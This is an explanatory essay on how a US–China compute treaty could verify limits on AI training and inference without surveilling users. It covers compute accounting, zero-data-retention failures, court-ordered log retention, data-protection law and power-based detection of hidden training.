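# Verifying AI inference under a compute treaty without surveilling users

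## What a compute treaty would have to check, and whose secrets are at stake

A compute treaty is an agreement between states to limit what they do with artificial intelligence by limiting what they do with the computers that run it. "Compute" is the industry's word for computing power, which in practice means specialised chips that companies and governments install by the thousand in data centres. The treaty is modelled on arms control, in which two rivals promise restraint and each wants evidence that the other is keeping its promise. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) explain that such proposals focus on chips rather than the other ingredients of AI because chips are physical objects, so a state can place controls on them that another state can check. Data and algorithms are much harder to control and check.

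Chips that can train a forbidden model can also answer the public's questions. To check whether a data centre is complying with the treaty, an inspector therefore has to learn something about machines that process people's medical concerns, legal drafts and source code. How much the inspector has to learn depends partly on the rule being checked and partly on who might be trying to cheat.

### Training, inference and tokens

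A large language model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers. Computers process an enormous quantity of text, compare the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Training the most capable models takes thousands of chips and lasts months. Inference is the use of the finished model, when chips apply the unchanged weights to a user's question (the prompt) to produce an answer. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so companies guard them closely.

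Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 97%, with thousands of others sharing the rest. This is one reason the same question can get different answers. The randomness comes from a generator that starts from a number called a seed. Someone with the prompt, the weights and the seed can in principle repeat the draw, but without the seed they can tell only whether the answer was likely.

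Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, uses "inference pipeline" for the whole path from prompt to answer, which may include filters, signature checks and logging as well as the model. A request may pass through several servers, each of which can affect the user's privacy. Checking only the model therefore does not establish how the rest of the pipeline handles the conversation.

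### Hashes and commitments

Many proposals for checking computers without reading their contents depend on hashes. A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to recover an unknown file from its hash. An inspector who holds the hash of a permitted model's weights can later check whether a file of hundreds of gigabytes matches it, without having kept a copy of the weights.

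A hash alone does not hide a short message. An inspector who holds the hash of a prompt and suspects that the user typed "am I pregnant" can hash that phrase and compare the two. A commitment prevents this by hashing the message together with a long random number. To commit to a message m, the company picks a random number r, computes c = H(r, m) with the hash function H, gives the inspector c, and keeps r and m secret. The inspector learns nothing useful from c, but the company can't later claim that the message was different, because it would need a different message that produces the same c. In a dispute, the company reveals r and m, and the inspector repeats the calculation.

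*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a treaty under which hardware produces commitments while the original computation runs, and the parties later use them to confirm that the records under examination are the true ones. The hardware's role matters because a commitment fixes a record whether or not it is true, so a company could otherwise write a false record and then commit to it.

### The proposed rules, and where they stand

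No compute treaty exists as of December 2026, and the United States and China have agreed only to much more limited measures. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but their September summit in Washington brought no major breakthroughs, according to Wu (2026) in the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The dialogue that followed covers model testing and serious incidents, with no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews (2026) in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*. In November the two presidents also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these agreements limits chips, and the United States is unwilling to go further, judging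 by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Doubts about verification are part of the political problem. When President Trump turned down an industry proposal to slow the development of the most capable models, the executive behind it conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be out of reach, as Hsiao (2026) recounted in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. Even so, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked their government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

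The oldest kind of proposed rule is a cap on training. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, drafted a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put numbers on the idea. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Their unit is the operation, a single addition or multiplication:

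- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may carry out a training run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a run needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so training a new model with that much compute would be illegal, though R1 itself could stay in service. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The first task of monitoring would be to determine whether the chips were running inference on existing models or training new ones. An ordinary chat service would therefore be inspected, even though the draft does not restrict its answers.

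A second kind of rule would allow inference only on listed models. The reasoning is that a cap on training comes too late once someone has trained a model that can do great harm just by being run. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control inference as well, which would take more invasive measures. The rule would have to cover general-purpose chips, which can run any model the operator loads. Gloria Z considers chips with the weights built into the metal, which physically could not run any other model, and finds them possible in theory but far too rigid for an industry that replaces its models so often.

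A treaty could also set rules about safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, collects hypothetical examples. States might have to test their leading models regularly for dangers to international security, filter certain inputs, run oversight checks on outputs, or stop deploying a model whose risks they cannot manage.

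Some of these rules require more intrusive inspection than others. To enforce a training cap, an inspector needs to know what kind of work the chips were doing. To enforce a list of permitted models, the inspector also needs to know which weights the chips used. A rule about filters is the hardest to check without intruding on users' conversations, because it concerns what people typed and what the model returned.

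### Three claims to verify

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover operates the computers and must show that it complies, and the verifier checks. Under a treaty, one party can hold both roles. A government can verify a company's compliance and then prove its own to a rival government, which may be doing the same in return at the same time. The prover files workload declarations, in which it states what it computed, when, with which model and on which chips.

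The example from here on is an invented service that has 10,000 chips, is permitted to run one model, and must produce a billion answers a day. Each chip therefore produces 100,000 answers a day, or slightly more than one a second. The verifier has to establish that the service's declarations are accurate, that the declared work complies with the rules, and that the declarations leave out no significant computation. Baker and colleagues divide these tasks into four subgoals, because they separate undeclared work in known data centres from work in hidden ones.

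| What the verifier must establish | Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | How the service, or its government, might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The declarations are accurate | 1.A | It declares that the permitted model wrote an answer, when a stronger, unlisted model wrote it |
| The declared work complies with the rules | 1.B | It truthfully declares answers that skipped a required filter, and hopes that nobody notices |
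| Nothing is missing at known sites | 2.A | It leaves some chips' work out of the declarations |
| There are no hidden sites | 2.B | It runs a second data centre that it has told nobody about |

If all four hold, the prover cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. If one fails, the other three are worth little, because a sensible cheat will pick the violation least likely to be discovered. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 99 times in 100 but an omission only 5 times in 100. Cheats would then choose omission, and the regime would catch them about 5% of the time, however good its test of declared answers.

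Searching for hidden sites poses little risk to users' privacy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes doing this mostly by tracking chips through their narrow supply chain, which doesn't reveal anyone's conversations. The conflict with privacy arises at known sites, where the machines process people's questions.

Completeness is hard to verify there because no single record can show that nothing else happened. The usual answer is compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart outline. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms that the register is correct, and the data centre then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. If verified declarations account for 237,600 of the example service's 240,000 daily chip-hours, 2,400 are left over, or 1%.

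### What one per cent can hide

That remainder sounds small. Take 10¹⁵ operations per second as a round figure for one chip, close to the peak speed of an H100:

- 10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations per second for the whole service
- 1% of 10¹⁹ = 10¹⁷ operations per second
- 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

So a prover who hides 1% of this service would pass the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run in about 28 hours, and the threshold at which they would ban training in four months. The hidden share amounts to 100 chips, six times what their draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

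This figure is rough. Chips rarely reach peak speed during training, and at 40% of peak the same run would take about 290 days. The prover also has to combine the diverted chip time into one working training run, which is easier with 100 chips set aside than with 15 minutes a day on all 10,000. However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a run one ninth the size would be enough, and the hidden 1% could finish it in about 13 days at peak speed. If the treaty also restricts inference, the prover can break it without training anything, because the same 1% can produce ten million answers a day from a forbidden model.

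Baker and colleagues want to catch larger uses of compute, involving thousands of chips over several months. At the same speed, 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the cap in the MIRI draft. They acknowledge that small violations can fall within a method's margin of error. They also see an advantage in the high threshold, because it leaves smaller-scale computing alone and so limits governments' reach.

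A verifier could shrink the margin to 0.1%, and the hidden run would then take more than three years. But someone would have to account for the chip-hours that the wider margin would have left unexplained, and the obvious way is to look more closely at what the machines were doing.

### Whose secrets

The service's users have the most personal stake in the treaty but take no part in negotiating it. Their secrets are their conversations and the metadata, such as each conversation's time, length and account. A log showing that one account wrote to the service at three every morning for a month reveals something about its owner even if nobody reads the messages. Gloria Z warns that strict enforcement of filters and content monitoring could turn into mass surveillance, and considers the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst ways such governance could fail.

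Companies want to protect their weights and code because a competitor who obtained them would gain the results of years of expensive work. The declarations that Baker and colleagues describe would contain model weights, training code and usage data, which are among a company's most sensitive files.

States have military and intelligence work to hide. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI on personal, corporate and state secrets, and that a future treaty may have to cover even those uses. They describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which a state believes the openness needed to show its compliance would make it less safe.

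The literature on verification tends to group all of these secrets together. Baker and colleagues use "confidentiality-preserving" to cover corporate property, state secrets and the privacy of individuals. They also observe that past verification methods had to avoid leaks that endangered security and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. Members of the public do not appear in that history, presumably because inspected sites such as missile silos had no private users. Using one term for all three is convenient, but it obscures the fact that a method can protect one of these parties while exposing another.

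Some services let users confirm that nobody at the company can read their messages. That confirmation is meaningful only if outsiders can examine the software, and Gloria Z points out that the company then has to open its code to audit without revealing its proprietary techniques. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, can hide the weights from an inspector, but the company that produces the proof still has the user's prompt in plain text. A daily total of chip activity exposes neither prompts nor weights, but it might show a rival government which week the defence ministry's computers were unusually busy. The two sides could also build a small, sealed computing cluster that both have inspected and that outputs only a verdict such as "pass" or "fail". This would suit the owner of the weights, but users might object to having their private conversations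 sent for checking to a machine that two governments jointly control.

The verifier also has secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and Harack adds that a prover who sees the questions in advance can prepare the model to pass the test.

### The dishonest operator and the hostile state

How well any of these protections works depends on the opponent, and commercial security and treaty verification deal with different opponents. In the commercial case, a customer rents computers from a cloud company and does not want the company's staff to look inside them. Chip makers developed secure enclaves, isolated parts of a chip that the operator is not meant to read, largely for this situation. A dishonest operator is a real but limited danger. It wants to read someone else's data, and it loses its customers if it gets caught.

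A state that wants to break a treaty has more to gain and far more to spend. It may hold the machines in its own buildings for years, have a laboratory work on the chips and pressure the firms that make them. It also has a different aim, which is to produce a false record that foreign inspectors will believe. It may well own the data already, so it has no need to spy on it. Scher and Thiergart design for this adversary and expect evasion attempts to come from well-resourced states. Harack makes a similar distinction, judging that the protections now built into commercial chips are probably good enough for checking commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to rely on them if the United States or China tried hard to break them. A device can therefore protect a user's messages from a curious employee reasonably well and still provide poor evidence between rival powers.

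The suspicion is mutual, because a monitoring device that one state installs in another's data centre could be used to spy. Harack and colleagues (2025) deliberately made pessimistic assumptions of this sort, and judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but would be able to after five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, is more cautious. It describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and leaves the search for arrangements that both countries could accept to further research and testing.

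## Company compute logs and conversations that are not stored

The simplest way to account for a data centre's chips is to have the company record how it uses them and someone else check the records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could work. The paper is about the pace of AI development rather than a treaty, and it proposes that AI companies move chips from "capabilities" research, which makes models more able, to serving customers and safety research. On the blog of their organisation, the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year the runaway acceleration they expect once AI systems do AI research. A company that claims to respect such a cap has to show how it used its chip-hours, and a treaty inspector at a known site has to establish much the same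 thing.

### From a log entry to a published percentage

The company first builds a database of all the computing it uses. Every entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window, and the other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | Who is recorded | What is recorded about the work | Is the text kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The employee who owns the job | Code, datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents involved | Not applicable |
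| Answers for customers | The account key or login | Model, number of tokens, whether the text feeds into training | Yes, except under zero data retention |
| Answers for the company's own staff | The account key | The same, plus any research jobs launched | Yes, except under zero data retention |
| Safety monitoring | The owner of the monitor | Model, number of tokens, and which workload it watches | Yes, except where the monitored text falls under zero data retention |

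The company then converts its chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI classifiers and human staff sort the workloads into capabilities and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its hardware sat idle. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, capabilities research takes 64% of the total, serving customers takes 19%, and idle chips account for 7%. Another 2% goes to customer conversations that the company later uses for training, which Dean and Larsen count towards capabilities. After the company slows down, the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%, and the share for serving customers rises to 51%.

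The sorting is the hard part, and Dean and Larsen concede that they can't give a crisp definition of capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026) attempt a definition in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather label harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research pass as something else.

Next, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If 5% of the computing in that category is mislabelled, the sample has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of including a mislabelled project. If 1% is mislabelled, the chance is about 26%. Someone would still have to recognise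 the project as mislabelled from the company's own description.

Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides this job into checking the declared work and ruling out hidden work, much as Baker and colleagues do. Reading the log more carefully helps only with checking the declared work.

### An error of about 6%

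Dean and Larsen do not think the basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. They based that figure on reasoning about possible attacks, not on a trial at a working company. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

It depends on the auditor succeeding at both jobs that Lifland describes. Two of the attacks that most worry Dean and Larsen don't require an explicit lie. A company can let research gradually move to outside computers that its log does not cover, or it can gradually come to describe capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly in each disclosure that they are doing neither.

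A 6% error may well be good enough for their purpose, since an auditor who is off by six percentage points can still tell a company that spends 66% of its computing on capabilities from one that spends 20%. A treaty that bans large training runs needs much more precision. If the error is 6% of all chip-hours, the operator of the example service could hide the work of 600 of its 10,000 chips. At peak speed, those chips would take about 19 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the MIRI draft bans training.

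Dean and Larsen list risks of cheating from inside a company, namely deceptive executives, staff who stretch the category definitions, and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. To discourage these, they want the disclosure to carry legal consequences, first through the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires of large AI developers and later through financial reporting or regulation. That could deter a company. But a government that wants to break a treaty can instruct both the company and a domestic auditor, and it controls the prosecutors who would punish a false report. We therefore can't assume that the 6% applies to a treaty between rivals.

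### What the auditor learns about users

The published totals are harmless to users, because nobody can learn anything about a person from the fact that customers used 19% of a company's computing. But the log the auditor sees has rows about individual users. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, one invented row shows that logged-in user 88213, whom the company can identify, sent 52,000 tokens through a small model on an Amazon chip.

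How much such rows reveal depends largely on the time window. One row per answer exposes a person's daily routine, while one row per account per month shows little more than a phone bill would. The company has no cost reason to prefer monthly rows. At 200 bytes a row, the example service's billion answers a day would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Storing the text itself would take 4 terabytes, assuming perhaps 4,000 bytes per conversation.

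The company could replace each account key with a random code before the auditor sees it. This would help protect users' identities, but probably only partly, because the pattern of a person's records can identify them. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people whose mobile phone records they studied. An AI log contains no location, so singling out a user would take more points, but a regular user generates dozens a day.

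Dean and Larsen would have companies log the full text of every conversation that zero data retention does not cover, an exception that mostly helps businesses. In August, OpenAI extended zero retention to its most capable models for eligible API customers (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*). The log might therefore omit the text of a bank's questions but include what someone asks the ordinary chat app about a rash.

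Transcripts matter because Dean and Larsen hope to enforce a cap on capabilities research. Whether work falls under that cap depends on its purpose, which may be visible only in the text. Lifland worries, for instance, that a model sold to the public could do AI research whose results return to the company. Under a treaty that only caps the size of training runs, inspectors could leave out the transcript column and lose very little.

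### Traffic without transcripts

Zero data retention removes only the text from a log entry. The auditor still sees the account key, the time, the model, the number of tokens, the type of chip and whether the conversation was used for training. That is enough to classify the computation under Dean and Larsen's definitions, which count an answer as "serving customers" because of who receives it, regardless of what it says, unless the company later trains on it. A private conversation therefore goes into the same category as any other customer's, but without the text the auditor cannot check that it belongs there.

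A dishonest company could easily exploit this. Its researchers could open an ordinary customer account, turn on zero retention and set a few thousand AI agents to work on better training methods. In the log, the account would look like that of a large customer who wants privacy, and the company could claim that it had not kept the conversations that would reveal the research.

One response, suggested by Westover and Sheffield's preference for overcounting, is to treat all unexplained computing as capabilities research. I think this would work badly for private conversations. A company that devoted 30% of its chips to zero-retention customers would exceed a 15% cap without doing any research, and the easiest way to comply would be to stop offering zero retention.

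 The rule would protect the cap by penalising privacy.

A less drastic check compares the chip time in the log with the number of tokens recorded. A model with 100 billion active weights performs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a chip working at a fifth of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second handles about 1,000 tokens a second. Over a day, 3,000 such chips would process some 260 billion tokens. If the log attributes a day of their time to private conversations but records only 50 billion tokens, the company should have to explain the gap. The check doesn't require the text of the conversations, but it is imprecise because real efficiency varies a lot with prompt length and time of day. The company also writes both numbers, so a careful cheat will make them agree, and only a measurement outside the company's control could expose the cheating.

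Deletion also makes it harder for the verifier to rerun a suspicious answer later. A rerun needs the original prompt, which is gone under zero retention unless the service keeps some sealed evidence for later challenges.

### Whether "not stored" is true

A promise of zero data retention covers less than its name suggests. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to many inference providers (firms that run models for others), defines the term strictly in *Zero Data Retention* as a provider storing no data for any period of time. But the company explains that its setting governs only the choice of provider and doesn't cover add-ons such as web search. OpenRouter still keeps its own activity logs, which customers can't have deleted.

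Outsiders can't easily tell whether providers keep even the narrow promise. The security company Dragos found a way to catch some that don't, which Moore (2026) describes in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained bait that existed nowhere else, such as a web address, a password or a key to an empty Amazon cloud account, so if anyone used the bait, the team knew which prompt had leaked. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, attackers had broken into at least three providers, the earliest in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them.

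*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, reports that the thieves at one provider took every request the team sent during several short periods and tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero retention. Dragos also found marketplaces where the lowest bidder handles a request and can read and keep the prompt. One Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted web addresses from over half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, separately acknowledged that its security software had saved links from forwarded requests and opened some of them. It switched the mechanism off for the routes it had confirmed, deleted the saved links, and said it had found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to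 third parties.

In response, OpenRouter dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models) from its zero-retention list, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed some of the 125 as a precaution, so the number is not a count of proven failures. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. In another case, Notion, a software company, disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had retained data despite a zero-retention contract (Kang, *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, 2026).

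These incidents involved theft, careless resale and overactive security software, and mostly concerned providers that run other people's models. They show that a company can break its promise without knowing it, but not that the largest AI companies ignore theirs. The bait method reveals a leak only when somebody uses the bait, so a provider that secretly stores prompts and never uses them would pass.

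Under a treaty, this uncertainty would leave users unsure whether an inspector could obtain a conversation marked "not stored", and inspectors unsure whether a company that says it has no transcripts is telling the truth. Outside audits may reduce this uncertainty. Vercel, a cloud company, now offers an "Audited ZDR" (zero data retention) label to providers after an independent security firm has examined their code and infrastructure, tested how they handle live traffic and published its findings (Lagonsin, 2026, *Vercel adds audited ZDR label for AI model providers*). The first three providers have only begun their audits. An audit also covers only the software that the auditors examined, which the provider can later change. Kang proposes instead to prove mathematically what the software can do with data and to have hardware attest that this software is running.

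### Logs that outlive their purpose

If a company keeps logs for an inspector, it can be made to hand them over to anyone else with the legal power to demand them. The clearest example so far is the lawsuit that the New York Times filed against OpenAI in 2023 for training on its articles. The Times wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced them. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days.

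OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but that June the district judge, Sidney Stein, ruled against it. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved under the order. In November, Wang ordered the company to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The users who wrote them were not parties to the case. Stein upheld that decision in January 2026, and a protective order restricts who may read the conversations.

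The preservation order did not cover business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. The best argument for not storing conversations is that text never written to disk is much harder to use, whereas a court can forbid a company to delete what it has stored.

Pressure on companies to keep records is growing. On 3 December 2026 the US Attorney General told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI systems did and what people instructed them to do. According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, the memorandum mentions zero data retention by name. It creates no new legal obligations, but a company that expects to have to justify missing records has a reason to keep more of them, and a treaty that rewards complete logs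 would add another.

### What the law requires before an inspector sees a log

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any log entry that relates to an identifiable person. A company can rely on a treaty obligation to hand over such entries only if the treaty has become part of EU or national law. It may share only the data that the purpose requires, and it must tell users who receives it. The conditions are stricter for transcripts, since many reveal a person's health, religion or politics. The GDPR also restricts handing personal data to foreign authorities. A demand from a foreign court or agency is generally enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, and a compute treaty could be drafted to serve as one.

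Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice affect how the log should be designed. In 2014 the court struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies retain everyone's metadata, because it interfered with private life far more than necessary. A duty to log every user's AI activity would invite the same challenge. In September 2025, in European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board, the court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify the people behind them. An inspector who receives coded account keys but can't access the company's list of names might therefore fall outside much of the regulation. The company would still have to tell its users about the transfer.

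American law has more gaps. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what communications providers may disclose, though courts have not settled how far it applies to chatbots. Where it applies, a provider generally needs a listed exception to reveal the content of messages, and a US government agency needs legal process to obtain customer records. But the act lets providers give records other than content to anyone who is not a "governmental entity", which it defines as an American federal or state body. A private auditor or even a foreign inspectorate could therefore receive account metadata more easily than the FBI. A Justice Department rule that took effect in 2025 restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China but exempts transfers that international agreements require.

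China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, forbid companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without government approval. It is unclear whether a treaty inspectorate would count as such a body, and no Chinese company is likely to risk finding out on its own. The two governments would have to write permission into the treaty for each data field. If the inspectorate can do its work with daily totals, it would struggle to justify to the EU why it also needs account keys.

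## Measuring power and traffic from outside the machines

An operator can make all the numbers in its own logs agree, but it has much less control over a meter that an inspector clamps around the cables feeding its chips, because the reading never passes through the operator's hardware or software. The chips have built-in counters for power and temperature, but the operator's software reads those. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that an operator could replay counter readings from permitted work while the chip does something else.

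### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. Each chip processes its own share of the text and calculates gradients, the numbers used to update the weights. The chips then exchange their gradients, apply the combined change and start again. They use more power while calculating than while exchanging, so the installation's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

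Inference lacks this shared rhythm. Requests arrive and finish at every step, so the ups and downs blur together.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows the rhythm even when it drifts. They simulated a data centre with a single meter on its power supply and found that two readings a second were enough. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best of the eight disguises they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model with that disguise.

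No one has yet repeated this at a real data centre. Measurements across a Microsoft cloud fleet, cited by Rahman and Tajdari (2026) in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, offer some independent support for the basic signal, because training and inference had different power patterns. But the training run in the simulation accounted for 90% of the AI load, while the hidden run that could break the MIRI draft's cap in four months would use only 1% of the example service's chips. The simulation doesn't show that a meter for the whole site could detect a run that small.

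An inspector can look for smaller runs by moving the sensor closer to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp put a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power while the chip updated the model's weights, a step that inference does not have. The chip draws less power then because moving data in and out of memory limits the speed of the step.

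The researchers also disguised training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. They tested a detector on each disguise after preparing it with examples of the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the hardest one only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a separate test for the weight update raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%.

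### A detector that knows only permitted work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector to recognise permitted work and flag everything else. Training software to recognise cheating instead would require its designers to think of the cheats first.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 as it ran a small language model. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. He cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers about the shape of the current. The detector repeatedly splits the permitted windows at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a given window from the rest. An unusual window takes only a few. He used separate recordings of permitted work to decide how unusual a window had to be before the detector flagged it.

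The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a day of recordings in which he had hidden bursts of training among permitted inference. The bursts lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The detector caught all 188 of the episodes he scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. This result slightly overstates its performance, because an alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began.

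There was one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated answers for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms while it was generating answers, though that period was so short that the true false-alarm rate during that work could be as high as six an hour.

The method depends on the reference, which is the set of recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. An inspector would notice that something was wrong, but a corrupt reference is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording, the detector can end up treating training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarm during permitted work, so the inspector has no reason to doubt it. When Kimpson added just 90 seconds of training to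 the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, detection of one hidden run fell to zero. An honest mistake in assembling the reference can also make the detector miss training.

Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and occasionally test the detector on real training. Even then, a detector can pass the test and still miss hidden training. After Kimpson added those 90 seconds, the detector still flagged more than 99% of training that ran openly on the chip but missed the hidden run completely.

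An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone trained a model, because the alarm was on almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation.

### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson's model had 168 million weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, has about 2,400 times as many. The experiment doesn't show whether one probe could monitor several chips at once, or whether the method would work on a service that runs many models and changes them often. The inspector would have to record every kind of permitted work, probably more than once, because in one check a reference recorded on a single day flagged 29% of ordinary answer generation on other days.

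If each of the example service's 10,000 chips had its own detector and each detector raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. Combining the signals from neighbouring chips could reduce that number, but Kimpson didn't test this. The rate also matters for privacy, because every alarm gives inspectors a reason to ask for logs or transcripts.

Kimpson also did not test whether the detector could tell a permitted model from a forbidden one when both are answering questions. A treaty that restricts inference to listed models would require a detector that can make this distinction.

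Checking only whether the electricity bill matches the declared work, without examining the patterns, is a poor way to detect hidden computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy needed for one operation on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, varied about 25-fold, mostly because of the precision of the numbers involved. An operator could do the declared work with less energy and use the savings for something else. In the worst case, an inspector reading the meter could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster.) They also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%.

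If the inspector can rerun some of the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the worst case falls to 5.9%, about the same as the 6% error Dean and Larsen hope to reach with audited logs. Total power is therefore a useful check on other evidence, but it cannot enforce a low training cap on its own.

### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting how fast the chips can communicate. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into "pods" of perhaps 128 chips. Chips within a pod would keep their fast connections, but the link from each pod to the outside would be very slow. The idea works because chips that train together have to exchange gradients for the whole model, while chips that answer questions only need to receive prompts and send back text. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rough figures for one pod are:

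- Training: 405 billion gradients × 2 bytes ≈ 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second
- Inference: 40,000 tokens a second × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes a second

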